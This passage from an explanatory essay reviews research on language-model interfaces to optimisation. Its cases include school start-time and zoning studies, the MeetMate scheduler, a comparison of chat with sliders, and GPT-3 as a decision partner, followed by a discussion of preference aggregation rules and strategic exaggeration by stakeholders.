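A year later, the researchers surveyed about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. That may be the number invited, because *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student poster about the survey, reports 6,304 responses. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was 4.09 among parents who got their first-choice start time, 2.73 among those who got their second and 1.84 among those who got their third. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many families got the time they wanted, and is weak evidence of whether they found the process fair.

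### Maps brought out preferences, but the tool overwhelmed most staff

San Francisco's plan for new school zones shows in more detail what officials learned from seeing solutions. The zones would determine which elementary schools a family can apply to for general education. The district wants diverse schools, short journeys and predictable assignments, but these goals conflict because the city is segregated by neighbourhood.

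*Optimization Meets Participation*, by Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, reports that district staff struggled to list all their constraints in advance. Many constraints depended on local geography, such as highways and hills, and staff could state trade-offs more easily when looking at real maps. The researchers asked for limits instead of weights because staff found limits more intuitive. Staff tightened the limits until no map could meet them, then chose which limit to loosen. This produced 242 maps. A staff member removed those with impractical shapes or with zones split by highways, parks or hills, and a scoring system helped reduce the list to 25.

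A few staff members who were comfortable with data made these choices in a spreadsheet. When the researchers tried the spreadsheet with a wider group, most found it too complicated and felt overwhelmed by the new information. The researchers have since built a prototype in which a language model turns typed requests into constraints and shows the new zones. They say it greatly speeds up the process, because staff no longer need a researcher to run each request. But a chat window addresses only part of the problem, because typing a request does not help someone understand what a 5 per cent shortage of seats means for a zone.

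The zones are not yet in use. The school board approved the policy in 2020, but the district has delayed it beyond the 2026–27 school year.

### Scheduling meetings by chat

An early study of people using a conversational optimiser was about the much smaller decision of when to hold a meeting. In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) began by asking 64 employees of a large technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled over a week. For each meeting, they wrote a request as if to a chatbot, looked at the times an ordinary calendar tool suggested and noted what was wrong with them.

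The diaries covered 114 meetings and contained 211 statements of preference. Of the opening requests, 57 per cent left out the length of the meeting and 28 per cent left out the period in which it should happen. Just over half of the later preferences concerned the day or time. Others depended on facts that were not in any calendar, such as when a parent had to collect a child, or whether a colleague's "meeting" was really time set aside for work.

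The researchers then built MeetMate, which connects a language model to constraint programming, a technique that searches for solutions satisfying a list of conditions. It works as follows:

1. The organiser enters the attendees and the length of the meeting in a form, which prevents the most common omissions.
2. The system suggests a time, and the organiser replies in ordinary language.
3. The language model decides whether to add a condition, delete one, change its priority, reply with a message or suggest a new time.
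4. If it adds a condition, it first checks that the system has the necessary information, then writes a short program that tests whether a given time meets the condition.
5. The system scores every possible time and returns the best, with a sentence on its advantages and drawbacks.

The score of a time t is

w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + wₙfₙ(t)

where fᵢ(t) is 1 if the time meets condition i and 0 otherwise. The system sets the weights so that a condition always takes precedence over everything below it on the list. With three conditions, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would do this, because a time that meets only the first scores 4 and one that meets the other two scores 3. This is lexicographic priority. The language model sets the ranking partly from the organiser's wording. In one example, a condition with the word "need" went to the top of the list, while the same condition with "if possible" went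 to fourth place.

Ten people from the diary study tried MeetMate in one-hour sessions. They played employees of an imaginary company and talked through their reasoning as they scheduled up to four meetings, most of which were designed to be difficult. Lawless and colleagues wanted to find design problems, so they did not report success rates or compare MeetMate with an ordinary calendar.

Some participants discovered preferences along the way. One repeatedly maintained that they always took the first time everyone was free, but then said they would refuse a 5:30 pm meeting after starting work at 7 am. Another wanted a 15-minute break after two hours of meetings, then described cases when they would skip it.

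Seven of the ten participants preferred several suggestions at once, partly because comparing them helped clarify what they wanted. They liked typing freely, but several found the back-and-forth slow, and one had to phrase the same preference in four ways. Participants suggested a form for fixed facts, such as working hours and who had to attend.

The language model made 14 errors during the sessions, six of which were faulty programs. In one case, a participant asked for a meeting within 24 hours and the model reversed the inequality, but the participant assumed the system was counting the hours differently. MeetMate showed neither the program nor the ranked list, so participants had little chance of finding the cause. MeetMate ran on GPT-3, and current models write far better code. But two of the errors came from different interpretations of a word, such as when the afternoon begins, and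 better programming would not prevent these.

### Do people do better with chat than with sliders?

Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, compared chat directly with other controls. They asked 18 people with experience in designing or building software to adjust the appearance of three web applications. Each had five settings, such as text size, and two objectives, such as users' speed and accuracy. A formula simulated the results of user tests. Participants had up to 20 minutes per application to find three Pareto-optimal designs, and used a different method for each:

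- With sliders only, they chose every design themselves.
- With the optimiser only, a program chose each design and they could not change it.
- With chat and sliders, they could type a request or choose settings by hand. For each request, the optimiser generated eight promising designs, and a language model picked the one that fitted best and explained why.

The researchers measured quality by hypervolume, which is the size of the region of objective values that a person's designs dominate. A larger region means a better set of trade-offs.

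| Comparison | Quality of the designs | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and sliders against optimiser only | Optimiser only was better | Chat and sliders gave more |
| Chat and sliders against sliders only | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Optimiser only against sliders only | Optimiser only was better | Sliders gave more |

Twelve of the 18 participants liked chat with sliders best, even though it produced worse designs than the optimiser did alone. Each of the other methods was the favourite of three participants.

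However, designers get a higher hypervolume score for covering the whole range of trade-offs. A designer who cares mainly about accuracy has no reason to explore very fast but inaccurate designs, and scores lower for ignoring them. The optimiser's advantage might shrink or disappear if the researchers measured how much each designer liked their final choice. Participants in the chat condition could also use sliders, so the results cannot show how well chat works by itself.

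In a second experiment, Niwa and colleagues compared their system with one in which designers guide the optimiser by marking ranges of settings it should avoid. Designers using chat produced equally good designs with less mental effort. This result is more encouraging for conversational optimisers, because both methods let people steer the search and differed mainly in how.

Evidence from people working on their own problems is more limited. Ceyhan suggests letting stakeholders practise on past or invented problems, then using the records of their requests, reactions and saved solutions to infer their preferences. The records would also show whether people make the same kinds of requests as simulated stakeholders.

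### People paired with GPT-3

Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people hidden preferences so that the quality of each decision could be measured exactly, as in the school experiment. They designed three tasks:

| Task | What each side knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer assignment | Each partner sees about 40 per cent of the scores for how well reviewers fit papers | Match eight reviewers to eight papers |
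| Travel planning | The user knows their own preferences; the assistant has a database of places | Choose three places to visit in a city |
| Group travel | Two users know their own commitments; the assistant sees both sets of flights and only part of their calendars | Choose a flight for each user |

The researchers discouraged people from simply exchanging numbers. In the reviewer task, they multiplied each partner's scores by a different hidden constant, so it helped to say that Alice suited a paper much better than Bob, but not that she scored 60. In the travel task, users saw only whether each preference was strong or mild, and positive or negative. They also saw a score for each proposed itinerary, to mimic how people can judge a plan without being able to explain their preferences beforehand.

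Pairs of people completed 409 conversations, typically in about eight minutes. On a scale from the worst possible decision to the best, their decisions averaged roughly 90 per cent for reviewer assignment and travel planning, and nearly 100 per cent for group travel. Thirteen people then held 77 conversations with GPT-3 as their partner. Their decisions were worse on average, although the conversations were longer. GPT-3's questions were general, such as whether the user had other preferences, and it often repeated similar proposals. It also invented flights and ignored users' firm statements about when they could not travel.

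GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the size of this gap is weak evidence about today's systems. A more useful finding is that GPT-3 still chose worse travel plans and reviewer assignments than two people did when it read their whole conversation and had only to make the final proposal. It had the necessary information but could not work out the best combination, which is the job that a conversational optimiser gives to a solver.

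GPT-3 also performed worse with a second copy of itself as the user than with a person. Lin and colleagues suggest that people partly made up for its failures by volunteering information and keeping the conversation on track. If this holds for newer models, tests with simulated stakeholders could underestimate how well a weak system works with people.

### One schedule for several people

A system that has learned each person's trade-offs still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose two parents care only about keeping start times stable, and a transport coordinator cares only about the peak load. Using the four Pareto-optimal schedules from the simplified school problem, we can give each person's favourite 100 points and their least favourite 0, with the others in proportion:

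| Schedule | Each parent | Coordinator | Total for all three | Lowest individual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | **200** | 0 |
| B | 62.5 | 19.4 | 144.4 | 19.4 |
| C | 25 | 42.0 | 92.0 | **25** |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Adding the utility scores selects A, which is perfect for the parents and the worst possible schedule for the coordinator. Protecting the worst-off person selects C, where nobody scores below 25. Multiplying the scores, a rule John Nash proposed for bargaining, selects B. All three rules use the same preferences, so better elicitation cannot settle which schedule is right.

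The totals also depend on the assumption that 100 points mean the same to everyone. A parent might lose a job over a new start time, while the coordinator might only have to redraw some routes. If the district tripled the weight of the coordinator's points, perhaps because bus savings benefit every school, D would have the highest total. This is the problem of units again, but here the scale determines whose wishes count for more.

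Each rule's result also depends on whose preferences are counted. A third parent with the same preferences would raise A's total to 300 but leave every schedule's lowest score unchanged. Adding utilities therefore favours large groups, while protecting the worst-off can give one person as much influence as a hundred others.

### Why people might overstate a wish

People who know that others' requests compete with theirs may gain by misstating their preferences. Suppose the district protects the worst-off person and is about to choose C. One parent falsely claims that any average change above 12 minutes is unacceptable, which lowers their stated score for C from 25 to 0. The lowest score for C is now 0, so the district chooses B instead. The parent's true score rises from 25 to 62.5, and the coordinator's falls from 42 to 19.4.

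The coordinator can do the same by insisting on a peak below 2,400 students. No schedule meets both demands, so the solver finds no solution, even though both people would have preferred B or C to their worst outcome. A conversational optimiser that turns every firm statement into a limit is especially vulnerable to this. MeetMate would have a related weakness if several people could talk to it, because its ranking would tend to put the preferences of those who wrote "need" above those of people who politely wrote "if possible".

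No rule fully removes the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any way, every rule that always picks one outcome either gives one person complete control or sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting their preferences. A district can still make exaggeration harder. It could give everybody the same number of points to divide among their wishes, so that anyone who overstates one wish loses influence over another. It could also check claims about facts, such as when a bus can return, separately from claims about how much something matters.

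### Can a language model mediate?

In Lin and colleagues' group travel task, the assistant chats privately with each of two people who want to arrive at about the same time. Each wants a cheap flight that avoids important commitments, and both must accept the final proposal. Human assistants nearly always found the best pair of flights. GPT-3 struggled to coordinate the two conversations and sometimes made a proposal after asking only one person what they wanted.

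The task avoids the hardest parts of mediation. The researchers fixed the scoring rule in advance, adding the value of each person's flight to a score for how close together they arrive. Both users received this total as their reward, so neither could gain by exaggerating. A parent and a transport coordinator don't share a reward, and they might not agree on the scoring rule either.

Jeloudar and colleagues' method produces scores and limits for one stakeholder group at a time, and leaves the district to combine them with standard voting or aggregation rules. This makes the choice of rule visible. A language model that took everyone's input and proposed a compromise would apply some rule without stating it. It could also lose the differences between roles, which discussion among simulated clinic staff has shown can easily disappear.

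Goodman proposes letting a family that objects to its new start time ask for a different one and see how this would affect everyone else. A conversational optimiser could provide this without deciding whose wishes should take priority. In the simplified school problem, a parent who asked for Ortega to start at 7:50 would see the effect on the peak load and on the other schools' start times. The parent could still exaggerate how much the early start matters, but other families would know what they would lose if the request were granted.
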